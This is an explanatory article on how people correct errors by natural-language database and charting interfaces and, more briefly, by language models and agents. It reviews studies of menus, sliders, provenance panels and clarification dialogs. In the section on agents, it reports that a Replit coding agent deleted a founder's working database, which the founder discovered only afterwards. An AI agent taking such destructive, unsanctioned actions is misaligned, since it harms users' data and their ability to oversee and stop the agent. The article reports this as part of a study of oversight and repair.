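# Interactive repair of AI errors, from database queries to language-model outputs

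## What a repair interface does and how to tell whether it works

A repair interface is any control that lets a person correct a computer system's output or its interpretation of a request. Examples include a drop-down menu that swaps one database column for another and the message box where someone tells a chatbot that its last answer was wrong. Designers build these controls because systems that take requests in ordinary language misinterpret some of them, and often only the person who made the request knows what it meant.

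Researchers have built and tested many of these controls for NL2SQL (also called text-to-SQL), the translation of questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They have given users menus, sliders, clarification questions and editable explanations. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since brought the same problem to almost every kind of text. People now correct a model's prose, its written reasoning and the plans of agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Companies also use people's ratings of answers in further training. How much the database work can teach about these newer cases depends on how much of its success came from the nature of queries, so it helps to start with a query.

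### One table, one question

Suppose a chain of shops keeps its orders in a table called `orders`:

| order_id | city | state | order_date | amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York | NY | 2026-01-14 | 200 |
| 2 | Buffalo | NY | 2026-02-03 | 150 |
| 3 | New York | NY | 2026-03-22 | 300 |
| 4 | Boston | MA | 2026-02-19 | 400 |
| 5 | New York | NY | 2026-04-08 | 250 |

Each row is one order and each column holds one kind of fact about it. A manager types "total sales in New York in the first quarter", meaning the city and the first three months of 2026. A correct translation is:

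```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE city = 'New York'
  AND order_date BETWEEN '2026-01-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

The conditions after `WHERE` are filters: the database drops every row that fails one of them. Orders 1 and 3 remain, and `SUM` adds their amounts to give 500. Now suppose the system writes this instead:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE state = 'NY'
  AND order_date BETWEEN '2026-01-01' AND '2026-03-31';
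```

The Buffalo order now passes the filter and the answer is 650. The query runs without errors, and 650 looks as believable as 500.

"New York" is an ambiguity point, a phrase with more than one valid reading for the data. "Sales" is another, since it could mean money or the number of orders. Real databases also spread facts over several tables, which creates another source of error. If the city were in a separate `stores` table and each order held only a store number, the query would need a join, which matches the rows of the two tables by that number. A join on the wrong column can credit orders to the wrong stores, again with no error message.

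*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) defines the task in general terms. The system receives a question and a schema, which lists the tables and columns in the database, and returns the query it rates most probable given both. The query is correct if running it gives the answer that the question implies. Such a system is a parser, meaning that it maps a sentence to a formal expression with a fixed grammar and an exact meaning. Most of today's parsers are themselves language models, but the advantages for repair come from the SQL they produce.

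### Four steps, and what a query offers at each

The manager looking at 650 has to notice that the number is wrong, trace the mistake to the filter on `state`, say that the filter should use `city`, and check that the new query contains that change and no other. Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair*, group the first two steps as error discovery and the last two as error repair. Separating all four is useful because people can fail at any one of them. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, found that eight people supervising AI agents followed much the same sequence: they confirmed, diagnosed, corrected and then had the agent redo the work.

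Earlier research on human–computer interaction by Hutchins and colleagues described two "gulfs", which *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (2026) applies to correcting AI output. The gulf of execution is the effort of turning an intention into something the system will act on. The gulf of evaluation is the effort of finding out whether the system did what the person intended. Stating a correction is part of execution, while noticing an error, locating it and checking the fix are mostly part of evaluation. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), which follows people building software with AI help, argues that designers have put far more work into execution, through prompt libraries, templates and sketch input, than into evaluation.

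**Noticing.** A query has an exact meaning, so software can derive an explanation from it that accurately describes what produced the answer. Mistakes can still be hard to notice. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited two collections of questions and reference queries that the field uses as answer keys. It found faults in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 that could be checked in Spider 2.0-Snow, even though people had written and reviewed this material. Those figures include ambiguous questions and mistaken background notes, so they overstate how often the SQL itself was wrong. In one example, the question was about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query used a column that also counts kindergarten.

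The answer alone is also a poor guide because, as Dave and colleagues point out, a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence, especially on a small database. If the Buffalo order were deleted from the table above, both queries would return 500. Researchers usually score parsers by execution accuracy, which means they run the parser's query and the reference query and compare the results. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, measured an average false-positive rate of 32.8% when they graded queries by results alone, even though they had a reference result to compare with, which the manager does not.

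An SQL query is divided into labelled parts, so a user can trace a mistake to a specific part. Ning and colleagues sorted the errors of three parsers by clause (a wrong filter, a missing join, a wrong column to return) and identified 48 types. A user can also test the parts separately. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) describes people who already knew SQL doing this, though the observation rests on a handful of sessions. But finding one mistake often leaves another. Of the 549 wrong queries that *Why, Where, How* (2026) examines, only 20% contained a single error and 54.1% contained exactly two.

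*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports how often AI agents recovered from errors in long computer tasks. Six models recovered 102 times without help, 145 times when told that there was an error, and 226 times when also told where it was. These results are at most suggestive for people, but they are a reason to measure noticing an error separately from locating it.

**Stating the correction.** A schema is a finite list, so an interface can put `city` and `state` side by side and let the manager pick. But some schemas are far too long for one menu. Jin and Zhu give an average of 812.1 columns per database for Spider 2.0-Snow. A user can also change one part of a query and keep the rest. In the three parsers that Ning and colleagues studied, between 3.9% and 19.6% of the wrong queries needed only a single word changed.

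Ning and colleagues conclude that people are also better at repairing such self-contained mistakes, which is plausible, but their evidence is weak. Their participants fixed 61% of errors in a value, such as a wrongly written name in a filter, and 47% of errors involving the wrong table. However, a second breakdown in the same paper puts value errors at 33% and table errors at 36%.

The database can run the corrected query immediately, so the user can compare the old and new answers as well as the two query texts. A local edit changes only the part the user pointed at, and any other change that comes with the correction is a side effect. Side effects are visible in SQL, but SQL doesn't prevent them. In a study by Ning and colleagues, one participant asked a chatbot to change a column in the `SELECT` part of a query and found that it had also changed the column in the join. A new result doesn't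 prove that the correction was right either, and another participant, who had menus and step-by-step explanations to work with, said "I did not trust my own edits".

### What prose, reasoning and actions lack

Free text lacks nearly all of this. Suppose the manager asks a chatbot for a summary and reads that New York had "a strong quarter, driven by demand in the suburbs". No schema lists the permitted alternatives to "strong", no rule defines when the word is true, and the summary can't be executed. The manager can edit individual parts of the text by hand, but this can leave a later sentence that depends on a deleted claim. If the manager asks the model to make the change instead, it may also rewrite sentences that were fine.

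A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, looks more like a query. It has steps, and a user can edit one and have the model continue from the edited version. But while the filter on `city` in SQL decides which rows count, a sentence in a chain of thought is not guaranteed to affect the answer. If the sentence played no part in producing the answer, correcting it won't help. Rerunning the model is also a less reliable test than rerunning a query, because models usually pick their words partly at random, so the answer can change without any edit.

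With agents, the gap is the lack of a harmless second try. Many of their actions are formal commands with exact meanings, such as deleting a table, and an agent typically chooses from a finite set of tools. But a wrong action can change or destroy data, whereas the manager's query only reads it, so a wrong query just returns a wrong number. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's working database, and the founder learned of it afterwards. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents, including this one, and concludes that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how someone has set up the agent, and not only on the model inside it. Even where every action is reversible, correction can be slow. Zhou and colleagues note that long agent tasks often run to 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes, and that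 one early mistake can force the user to start again.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply "high-risk" AI systems in a form that lets human overseers understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system safely. The article does not explicitly require that they be able to correct one part of an output and keep the rest. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

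### Whether the user makes things better

Giving people the power to correct a system does not guarantee better answers, because people also "correct" things that were right. A simple piece of accounting, devised for this reference and not taken from any study, keeps track of both effects:

**final accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e · d · r**

Here e is the model's error rate, f is the chance that the user spoils a right answer, d is the chance that the user notices a wrong one, and r is the chance of fixing it once noticed. The first term is the share of answers that the model gets right and the user leaves right, and the second is the share that the model gets wrong and the user fixes. The value of r depends on locating the error, stating the correction and avoiding side effects, since a fix that breaks something else leaves the answer wrong.

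Take a user who notices half of all errors (d = 0.5), fixes 60% of those (r = 0.6) and spoils one right answer in twenty (f = 0.05):

| Model's error rate | Accuracy of the model alone | Right answers that survive | Wrong answers rescued | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80% | 76.0% | 6.0% | 82.0% |
| 0.07 | 93% | 88.4% | 2.1% | 90.5% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 93.1% | 0.6% | 93.7% |

The same user behavior raises accuracy with the weakest model and lowers it with the other two. The user helps only when e · d · r is larger than (1 − e) · f, which here requires an error rate above one in seven. At an error rate of 2%, even a user who noticed and fixed every mistake would spoil enough right answers to lower accuracy from 98% to 95.1%. With the original d and r, the user could spoil only about 0.6% of right answers and still break even at that error rate.

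Current parsers fall on both sides of that line. Dave and colleagues report that the best published result on BIRD's hidden test questions is 81.67%, so e is about 0.18, although faults in the answer key probably account for some of that. On a version of BIRD Mini-Dev with corrected reference queries, Zhu and Choi's model scored 93.0%, which is roughly the middle row and level with the 92.96% they use as the human standard.

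The formula is crude because it treats every answer as either right or wrong, treats every mistake as equally serious, and holds d and f fixed while e changes. In practice, d and f probably fall as e falls. People who rarely see an error may stop looking, which lowers d, and Wang and colleagues found incidents in which supervision lapsed while the system was still performing as expected. The same people may also make fewer unnecessary changes, which lowers f.

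A test can measure f only if it includes some correct answers. Ning and colleagues showed participants a video on how to fix errors, then gave them only incorrect queries. This sets e at 1, so the first term disappears. The participants' average accuracy of 56% therefore estimates d · r among people who had good reason to expect a mistake. It doesn't measure how often they would have broken a correct query.

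## Drop-down menus and sliders in DataTone and Eviza

Ambiguity widgets are menus and sliders that show how a system has interpreted a phrase and let the user choose another interpretation. The menu that lets the shop manager swap `state` for `city` is one example. *DataTone* (Gao, Dontcheva and colleagues, 2015) introduced these widgets in a program that draws charts from typed questions.

### Keeping several readings of one question

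DataTone works on a single table. It lists every run of consecutive words in the question, from single words up to the whole sentence, and tags the relevant ones with one of eight categories. These include column names, values stored in the table, numbers, time expressions and operations such as "average" or "less than". If the words exactly match a known term, DataTone tags them immediately. Otherwise it scores them against the possible matches in two ways. One score measures closeness of meaning in WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms and broader terms, so "family income" comes out close to a column called "median household income". The other measures similarity of spelling, which catches typing mistakes. DataTone keeps the higher score:

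**similarity = max(WordNet similarity, spelling similarity)**

DataTone discards any match below 0.8, a threshold Gao and colleagues chose because it worked well in practice. If several matches remain, DataTone keeps them all and shows a menu for the phrase.

Their main example uses a table of Olympic medal winners and the question "show me medals for hockey and skating by country". Three words in it are ambiguity points:

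| Word | Readings |
|---|---|
| medals | total, gold, silver, bronze |
| hockey | ice hockey, field hockey |
| skating | figure skating, speed skating, short-track speed skating |

With one reading per word, the question has 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible meanings, but the menus need only 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 entries. Suppose the analyst picks gold medals, ice hockey and speed skating. In simplified form, the query is:

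```sql
SELECT country, SUM(gold)
FROM medal_winners
WHERE sport IN ('Ice Hockey', 'Speed Skating')
GROUP BY country;
```

`GROUP BY` produces one total per country. Each menu controls one item in the query, so switching from gold to silver replaces `gold` with `silver` and leaves the rest of the query unchanged. DataTone drops readings whose queries return nothing, or too little to chart, then ranks the others and charts the top one. A second set of menus, to the left of the chart, controls its type, colours and grouping.

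The menus also adapt to one another. In a question about "unemployment under 5%", the percentage rules out a column that counts unemployed people and leaves the unemployment rate. When the user picks a type of chart, DataTone removes any readings of the data that such a chart can't display.

DataTone also stores corrections and uses them to rank the readings of later questions:

**score = default score + 0.5 × (sum of recency values for past choices of that reading)**

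A recent choice has a higher recency value than an old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that figure skating starts at 0.9 and speed skating at 0.8. One choice of speed skating, with a recency value of 1, raises it to 1.3, and the next question about skating will start with speed skating. Gao and colleagues call this a soft constraint because it changes the order of the readings without ruling any out. DataTone also treats a menu that the user leaves alone as a weaker sign of agreement, so overlooking a wrong reading makes it more likely to come up again.

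### Sliders for vague words

"Hockey" has two readings in the Olympic table, but "large" could mean any size above some unstated limit. Setlur, Battersby and colleagues (2016), in *Eviza*, extended ambiguity widgets to such words. They worked at Tableau, a company that makes charting software, and their system answers questions about a chart that is already on the screen. One of their examples is a map of earthquakes in the United States, with the request "find large earthquakes near California". Eviza links "large" to the magnitude column and "near" to distance, then fills in a number for each. Written as SQL filters, its first reading would be:

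```sql
WHERE magnitude >= 5
  AND miles_from_california <= 100
```

Eviza takes the magnitude of 5 from WolframAlpha, an online knowledge base that rates an earthquake of that size as "moderate", and measures the 100 miles from the state's border. Both numbers are guesses at what the user meant, so Eviza displays each one as a slider below the map. It treats time the same way, initially interpreting "near August" as one month on either side. If the user lowers the magnitude to 4 and then asks "how about near Texas?", Eviza keeps "large" at 4.

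DataTone and Eviza both draw a chart first and let the user correct it afterwards. Setlur and colleagues contrast this with an older system that delayed the first chart by asking one question after another until the request was complete. *NL4DV* (2020), a toolkit for building such interfaces, made the menus easy to reuse. It rebuilds DataTone's medals example, and *Facilitating Conversational Interaction in Natural Language Interfaces for Visualization* (2022) puts similar menus into a chatbot. The chatbot waits until the user has settled every ambiguity before it draws anything. Drawing a chart first saves time if the system guesses correctly, but it relies on the user to notice a wrong guess.

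### What the user studies measured

Gao and colleagues had 16 people use both DataTone and IBM's Watson Analytics, a commercial product that responded to a typed question with a list of questions it could answer. In a pilot, participants who received direct instructions copied the wording and usually got the right chart on the first attempt, so they had little need for the menus. The main study therefore gave participants facts, such as North Dakota having the fewest people without jobs, and asked them to make charts that demonstrated those facts. In ten minutes, participants correctly charted an average of 5.43 facts with DataTone and 2.00 with Watson. Fourteen of the 16 preferred DataTone.

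The study measured correctness, but most of DataTone's lead over Watson in correct facts came from speed. Participants attempted 5.56 facts with DataTone and 2.38 with Watson, and got roughly 98% and 84% of them right. The two products also differed in far more than their menus, and Gao and colleagues say their study compared whole systems. Participants used DataTone's data menus about six times each and its chart menus about seven. The study did not measure how often DataTone's first chart was wrong, how many of those errors people noticed, or how often someone used a menu to change a correct chart into a wrong one.

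A test of NaLIR, an earlier system, gives better evidence for menus themselves. In *Constructing an Interactive Natural Language Interface for Relational Databases*, Li and Jagadish (2014) compared the system with and without its choice menus. The 14 users got 88 of 98 database questions right with the menus and 64 of 98 without them. Everyone used the version without menus first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

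Setlur and colleagues timed 12 employees of a software company, who completed five tasks in an average of 167 seconds with Eviza and 381 seconds with Tableau's ordinary menus and drag-and-drop controls. The clock stopped once a participant had produced the required view, so these times don't show how often people would have settled for a wrong chart. The researchers' observations of the sessions are more useful here. Eight of the 12 participants typed something ambiguous, and at least two of them overlooked the sliders at first because the sliders were below the chart. Another participant successfully averaged data over ten years but couldn't tell whether Eviza had done the calculation correctly.

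Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) set out to solve that last problem in *XNLI*. They first watched nine analysts explore a table of films with a system built on NL4DV, and collected 80 results that differed from what the analysts wanted. The analysts located the cause of 48 and corrected 30. Their difficulties depended on the kind of error. They located only 5 of the 14 errors in which the parser had picked an unintended column, and corrected 5. They located 6 of the 9 in which it had missed an operation but corrected just 1, probably because they didn't know which wording the parser would accept.

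XNLI adds a panel that shows a chart's provenance, the steps that led from the question to the result. The panel lists the columns, the filters and calculations, and the chart settings. It also shows sample rows before and after each step, much as the earlier system DIY does for SQL. In one example, the parser misreads "no less" as "less" and keeps only films that earned under 100 million dollars. The panel shows this filter and the resulting drop from 709 films to 352. Pointing at the filter highlights the words it came from, and clicking it opens a box where the user can correct it.

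Twelve people then tried to reproduce 12 target charts, half with XNLI and half with a simpler version that offered only the question box, an overview of the data and the chart. They completed 96% of the charts with XNLI and 81% with the simpler version (p = 0.0066, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap). They took 540 seconds with XNLI and 600 with the simpler version, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.20). Because the simpler version lacked both the explanations and the adjustment controls, the study can't separate their effects. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a version with simple ambiguity widgets would have made a better comparison.

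Participants consulted the panel for 79 of the 95 results they had not expected. In 42 of those cases they then used its controls or wording hints, and in the other 37 they read the explanation and reworded the question themselves. They preferred the controls for small changes, such as a different number in a filter, and rewording for changes that took several steps.

Errors were unusually easy to notice in all three chart studies because participants knew what the finished chart had to show, and XNLI's participants even had a picture of it. Li and Jagadish's participants were closer to the manager's position when they used NaLIR without its menus, and they noticed only seven of its wrong answers.

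### Why a menu or slider can make a precise correction

These controls depend on a limited set of possible interpretations. The Olympic table contains two sports with "hockey" in their names, so DataTone can list both. As Li and Jagadish observe, people often find it easier to recognise the right expression than to compose it. A menu also reminds users who had forgotten that the data includes field hockey. A slider offers many more values, but they all lie on one scale, and the user doesn't have to know the name of the underlying column.

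Each control also changes only one parameter. If the analyst instead rewrites the whole question to switch from gold to silver, the parser has to interpret every word again and may read "skating" differently. DataTone's adapting menus are a partial exception, since a new chart type can change which readings of the data remain available. Carrying settings over from one question to the next can also cause side effects. One Eviza user asked for a trend line and was surprised to find countries from the previous question still highlighted. Another asked for an average and found the old minimum and maximum still on the chart.

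The result of a change is immediate and exact. Every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more is also of magnitude 4 or more, so lowering the slider from 5 to 4 can add points to the map but never remove any. The user can predict the direction of the change and check it at a glance. Feature steering, which gives people a similar dial for a language model's internal activity, does not guarantee such predictable results. Without visible filters, people have to make this check by hand. One participant in Feng and colleagues' study, who used the simpler version of XNLI, retyped a question with a different range to find out whether the filter had worked, and was still unsure afterwards.

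### Errors that have no menu

DataTone can offer a menu only where it has found more than one reading. In Feng and colleagues' pilot, the parser took the word "high" in a question about films as part of a title and kept only films with "high" in their names. It had no other reading to offer. Feng and colleagues describe such misreadings as "unknown to the system", so XNLI shows its steps even where it has detected no ambiguity.

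The `orders` table from the previous section probably has the same problem. "New York" exactly matches an entry in the `city` column, and DataTone looks for approximate matches only when it finds no exact one, so it would miss "NY" in the `state` column. A manager who meant the state would get the city's figure, 500, instead of 650 and would see no menu.

Sometimes the system detects the ambiguity but offers the wrong control. One Eviza user typed "find recent earthquakes" and received a slider for the number of most recent earthquakes. She wanted to set a range of dates, such as "since March", which the slider didn't allow.

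Menus help less with errors in how the parts of a request fit together. Srinivasan and Stasko (2017) tested Orko, a system for exploring networks, with six people. One user asked for the connections of three footballers, but Orko matched only two of them and listed the third in a menu as an alternative. Choosing him would have replaced one of the others. NaLIR's menus eliminated all 15 failures in matching words to the database, but reduced failures in working out sentence structure only from 19 to 10, because the correct structure was often missing from the five that NaLIR offered.

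An ambiguity widget only swaps one value for another, so it can't add a condition the parser missed or change an "and" to an "or". XNLI also lets users add a filter from the list of columns, though one participant still asked for a way to join conditions with "or". More controls would let users fix more of these errors, but a panel that could express any query would amount to a query editor, and users would have to do much of the learning that typed questions were meant to avoid.

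Tableau and Microsoft both sold products that drew charts from typed questions and let users adjust the result, and both companies have turned to generative AI. Tableau launched Ask Data in 2019, but customers complained that they still had to know field names and keywords. Tableau removed it from its cloud service in February 2024, according to the *Ask Data Usage* help page. Microsoft (2025) scheduled the full retirement of its Q&A feature in Power BI for December 2026 and directs users to its Copilot assistant. The complaints about Ask Data were about the narrow range of language it accepted, which is a separate problem from how people correct a misreading. A language model accepts far more varied wording and can also generate the menus and sliders, as the later system ARCS does.

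## Entity menus, query diagrams and clarification dialogs tested against hand editing

A user who knows some SQL can fix a parser's mistake by editing the query. Gao and colleagues and Setlur and colleagues compared their menus and sliders with other charting software, so their studies don't show whether such controls work better than hand editing. Ning and colleagues compared three SQL correction tools with hand editing. DIY combines menus with a step-by-step explanation, SQLVis draws the query as a diagram, and MISP asks the user questions. None of them led to measurably more correct repairs. The tools couldn't make many of the corrections people needed, but the experiment was also too small to detect anything except a large improvement.

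### How the tools explain and change a query

Narechania, Fourney and colleagues designed Debug-It-Yourself, or *DIY* (2021), for people who can't read SQL but have to judge whether an answer is right. It links words in the question to the matching parts of the query, and users can change a link with a drop-down menu. It also splits the query into a series of shorter ones, describes each in plain language and shows its result. DIY uses a small, relevant sample of the database for all of this, so users can redo the calculation by hand.

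For the shop manager's wrong query, which filtered on `state = 'NY'` and returned 650, an explanation of this kind would show the orders from New York State, then those from the first quarter, then their sum. If the sample included the Buffalo order, the manager could notice the mistake and map "New York" to `city` instead, but without that order nothing in the list would reveal it. Narechania and colleagues tested DIY in an exploratory study with 12 users and reported both benefits and room for improvement.

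Miedema and Fletcher's *SQLVis* (2021) aims to help students write SQL. It draws a query as a graph showing its tables, the columns it returns and the keys, which are the columns that link one table to another. If the shop kept its cities in a separate `stores` table, the graph would show which column connected `stores` to `orders`, a link that is easy to misread in the text of a long query. SQLVis only displays the query, so the user still has to correct the SQL by hand.

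MISP, short for model-based interactive semantic parsing, steps in while the parser is still writing. Yao, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing*, built it around parsers that produce a query one component at a time, such as a column or a comparison, and give each choice a probability. MISP asks the user about a choice *o* when

**p(o) < p\***

where p\* is a threshold that the designers set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parser gives `state` a probability of 0.6 and `city` 0.3. With a threshold of 0.8, MISP asks whether the query needs a condition on `state`. If the manager answers no, MISP bars that choice and the parser tries its next option, which is `city`. MISP offers up to three alternatives in this way, and if the user rejects them all it goes back to the original choice.

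With a threshold of 0.5, MISP would show no question and the wrong filter would stay in the query. A higher threshold catches more mistakes but requires the user to answer more questions, and no practical threshold catches a mistake to which the parser assigns a probability near 1. DataTone's menus have the same limitation.

### Clarification questions with simulated and real users

When MISP appeared, its main rival was *DialSQL* (Gur, Yavuz and colleagues, 2018), a system that checks finished queries. It uses a separately trained model to guess which part of a query is wrong. In one example, the question is which countries joined NATO before 2004, but the parser's query counts the countries that joined in 2004. DialSQL asks whether the user wants the total number. The user says no and chooses "all the results" from a short list. DialSQL then asks whether the joining date is 2004. The user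 says no again and picks "before 2004", which fixes the remaining error.

Both teams relied mainly on a simulated user, a program that answers questions by looking at the correct query. They used WikiSQL, a large collection of questions, each about a single table, and a parser called SQLNet, which on its own reproduced the reference query about 61% of the time. DialSQL raised this to 69.0% with an average of 2.4 questions per query. MISP, with its threshold at 0.8, reached 72.9% with 1.1 questions. It also needed no extra training, because it reuses the probabilities the parser already produces.

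These scores show what a dialog could achieve if the user always answered correctly. Each team also sampled 100 questions for a test with real people and had three people work through every one:

| System and parser | Parser alone | With a simulated user | With real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialSQL with SQLNet | 58% | 75% | 65% |
| MISP with SQLNet | 58.0% | 77.0% | 63.3% |
| MISP with SQLova | 83.0% | 92.0% | 83.7% |
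| MISP with SyntaxSQLNet | 18.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% |

The figures are the share of queries that matched the reference. In every row, accuracy rose less than half as much with real people as with the simulated user, and it barely rose at all with SQLova, the strongest parser. When queries were judged by whether they returned the right result, SQLova scored 89% alone, 95% with the simulated user and 88% with real people. A one-point loss on 100 questions is too small to prove that the dialog did harm, but it is consistent with the reasoning in the first section that a better parser leaves users fewer errors to fix and more correct queries they could break.

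The people in MISP's test were at a disadvantage compared with real users because they were answering for someone else. One question was "name the city for kanjiža", and a stranger could hardly tell from it that Kanjiža is listed as an urban settlement. Yao and colleagues checked the cases where a person and the simulated user chose differently, and found that in 80% of them the question was ambiguous or the reference query was wrong. When the evaluators could see the table's contents and the correct SQL beforehand, SQLova's results rose to 93.7%. But showing people the correct SQL makes them much like simulated users, so the score for a manager asking their own question is probably between 88% and 93.7%.

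Users were also asked about choices that were already correct. In DialSQL's test, 15% of the answers were "none of the above", which Gur and colleagues say commonly happened when DialSQL tried to replace a correct condition. With SQLNet and a threshold of 0.5, 16.9% of MISP's questions were about correct choices. Yao and colleagues also tried identifying doubtful choices by switching off random parts of the parser and measuring how much the probabilities changed, but for about the same number of questions, this raised the share about correct choices to 32.1%.

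The last row of the table uses Spider, a collection of around 10,000 questions whose queries often combine several database tables. Clarification questions helped less on Spider, even in simulation. Yao and colleagues ran MISP on the full development set and had it ask about every query component, with up to ten alternatives for each. The simulated user answered almost 15 questions per query, and accuracy rose from 19.0% to only 52.2%. In many of the remaining cases, the right option was too far down the parser's list, or an earlier mistake had made every later option wrong. Ning and colleagues also took their test queries from Spider.

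### What the parsers got wrong

Before testing any tools, Ning and colleagues collected the mistakes that three parsers, SmBop, BRIDGE and GAZP, made on 2,288 Spider questions. They left out questions that Spider labels "extra hard". They sorted the mistakes by clause and by what the parser got wrong: a table, a column, a value, a condition, a calculation such as a sum, or the need for a whole clause or keyword. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, added a fourth parser that uses GPT-4.

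Filter mistakes were the most common error in three of the four parsers, and appeared in 31% to 48% of each parser's wrong queries. The parsers had higher failure rates on rarer constructions. All four failed on at least half of the queries with `UNION`, which merges two sets of results, although the counts imply that the test contained only 16 such queries.

Menus let users swap one column or value for another, which can't fix missing or superfluous clauses and keywords. Such mistakes appeared in 25% of SmBop's wrong queries, 29% of BRIDGE's, 41% of GAZP's and 33% of the GPT-4 parser's, so a menu alone could not have fully repaired those queries. GAZP, the least accurate of the four parsers, had the highest share, but the GPT-4 parser, the most accurate, had a higher share than SmBop or BRIDGE.

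"Wrong" here means that the query returned something different from Spider's reference query, and the reference is not always right. One of the published examples is the question "What are the different membership levels?" BRIDGE wrote:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT level FROM member;
```

BRIDGE's query lists each level once, as the question seems to ask. The reference query counts the levels instead, so Ning and colleagues recorded BRIDGE's as an error.

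The longer version also looked for a cause. Two people marked the important words in 200 questions, and the researchers compared these with the words that most affected SmBop's output when replaced by similar ones. The two sets overlapped less when SmBop's query was wrong. Ning and colleagues suggest letting users see and correct which words a parser attends to. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence is a correlation in one parser, and the overlap didn't differ significantly between types of error.

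### The experiment

Ning and colleagues recruited 26 people aged 20 to 30 from a university campus. Nine were new to SQL, ten knew the basics and seven were experienced. After a tutorial video, each had 45 minutes to repair as many queries as possible, and they got through 22 on average. The software drew each query at random from the three older parsers' mistakes and randomly assigned it to hand editing, DIY, SQLVis or MISP. Participants could edit the SQL by hand in every condition, so the experiment measured what each tool adds to hand editing.

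| Method | Correct repairs | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hand editing | 55% | 109.7 seconds |
| DIY | 56% | 110.9 seconds |
| SQLVis | 60% | 115.9 seconds |
| MISP | 53% | 128.5 seconds |

The differences in accuracy (p = 0.82) and time (p = 0.52) were not significant. Nor were there significant differences in accuracy when the repairs were split by clause or by kind of misunderstanding. The strongest sign of a difference was in filters, where participants fixed 62% of the errors with MISP and 40% to 42% with the other methods (p = 0.10).

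Splitting them by difficulty gave a significant result for time:

| Method | Easy queries fixed | Medium queries fixed | Hard queries fixed | Time for an easy query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand editing | 64% | 64% | 21% | 31.8 seconds |
| DIY | 71% | 64% | 36% | 55.8 seconds |
| SQLVis | 79% | 71% | 36% | 79.0 seconds |
| MISP | 79% | 50% | 29% | 95.7 seconds |

On easy queries, people editing by hand finished in a third of the time they took with MISP (p = 0.04). It makes sense that operating a tool slows down someone who can already see the mistake. But Ning and colleagues ran about 30 such tests on accuracy and time, and with that many, one or two p-values will usually fall below 0.05 by chance.

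All three tools look better than hand editing on both easy and hard queries, but these percentages are based on very few attempts. Every accuracy figure in the table is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests 14 attempts in each cell. If so, the gap between 21% and 36% on hard queries is three successful repairs versus five.

### Why the tools did not help more

DIY's menus could only replace one item with another. When a query had missing, extra or wrongly arranged clauses, participants had to edit the SQL themselves. This frustrated some of them enough that they stopped turning to DIY first. DataTone's menus have the same limit, but it comes up more often with Spider's queries, which are more complicated than a typical chart request. *Grounding Natural Language Database Queries with Interactive Explanations* (2024) also concludes that menus and multiple-choice questions are too restrictive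 for complex errors.

Participants also had trouble telling whether a correction had worked. DIY's explanation helped them notice some mistakes, and one said that an empty result at an intermediate step had alerted them to a problem. But DIY gave participants little help in checking the new query after an edit.

MISP had the most serious problems. Ning and colleagues' version asked people to choose from a list of places where the error might be, and also accepted typed corrections. For some queries, none of the options made sense to the participant. Other queries had errors in several places, which one choice couldn't fix. This is probably a common problem, since wrong queries often contain more than one error.

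Even when MISP interpreted a request correctly, it could change other parts of the query. The participant who asked for a different column in the `SELECT` part found the `JOIN` altered too, probably because once a user rejects a component, MISP's parser chooses everything after it again. This leaves the rest of the query to a parser that has already made a mistake, whereas a DIY menu swaps only one item in a finished query. MISP also didn't explain its new query, so the user had to reread the whole thing to find out what had changed.

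How often people used the tools depended on how much SQL they knew:

| Experience with SQL | Used DIY when available | Used SQLVis when available | Used MISP when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to SQL | 86% | 88% | 38% |
| Knew the basics | 84% | 90% | 44% |
| Experienced | 53% | 43% | 41% |

One experienced participant called DIY's step-by-step execution redundant, "since most errors can be found at first glance". Another said MISP sometimes gave a wrong answer and no clues for checking it. Experienced users did like DIY's word links and sample tables, which helped them find mistakes without explaining SQL they could already read. Less experienced users valued the explanations more, and one said reading the shorter sentences first had finally helped them understand the long query.

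Ning and colleagues think earlier studies of these tools were more encouraging mainly because they used easier data. Older parsers failed on simple queries, which are also easy to repair. As parsers improve, their remaining mistakes may be harder for people to fix too. In this experiment, participants fixed 73% of the easy queries and only 30% of the hard ones.

### People preferred DIY without repairing more

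After the session, participants ranked the four methods by usefulness. Thirteen of the 26 put DIY first and nobody put it last. Sixteen put MISP last and only one put it first. Seven put hand editing first, and five chose SQLVis, the method with the highest measured accuracy. Despite their very different rankings, DIY and MISP were only three percentage points apart in correct repairs.

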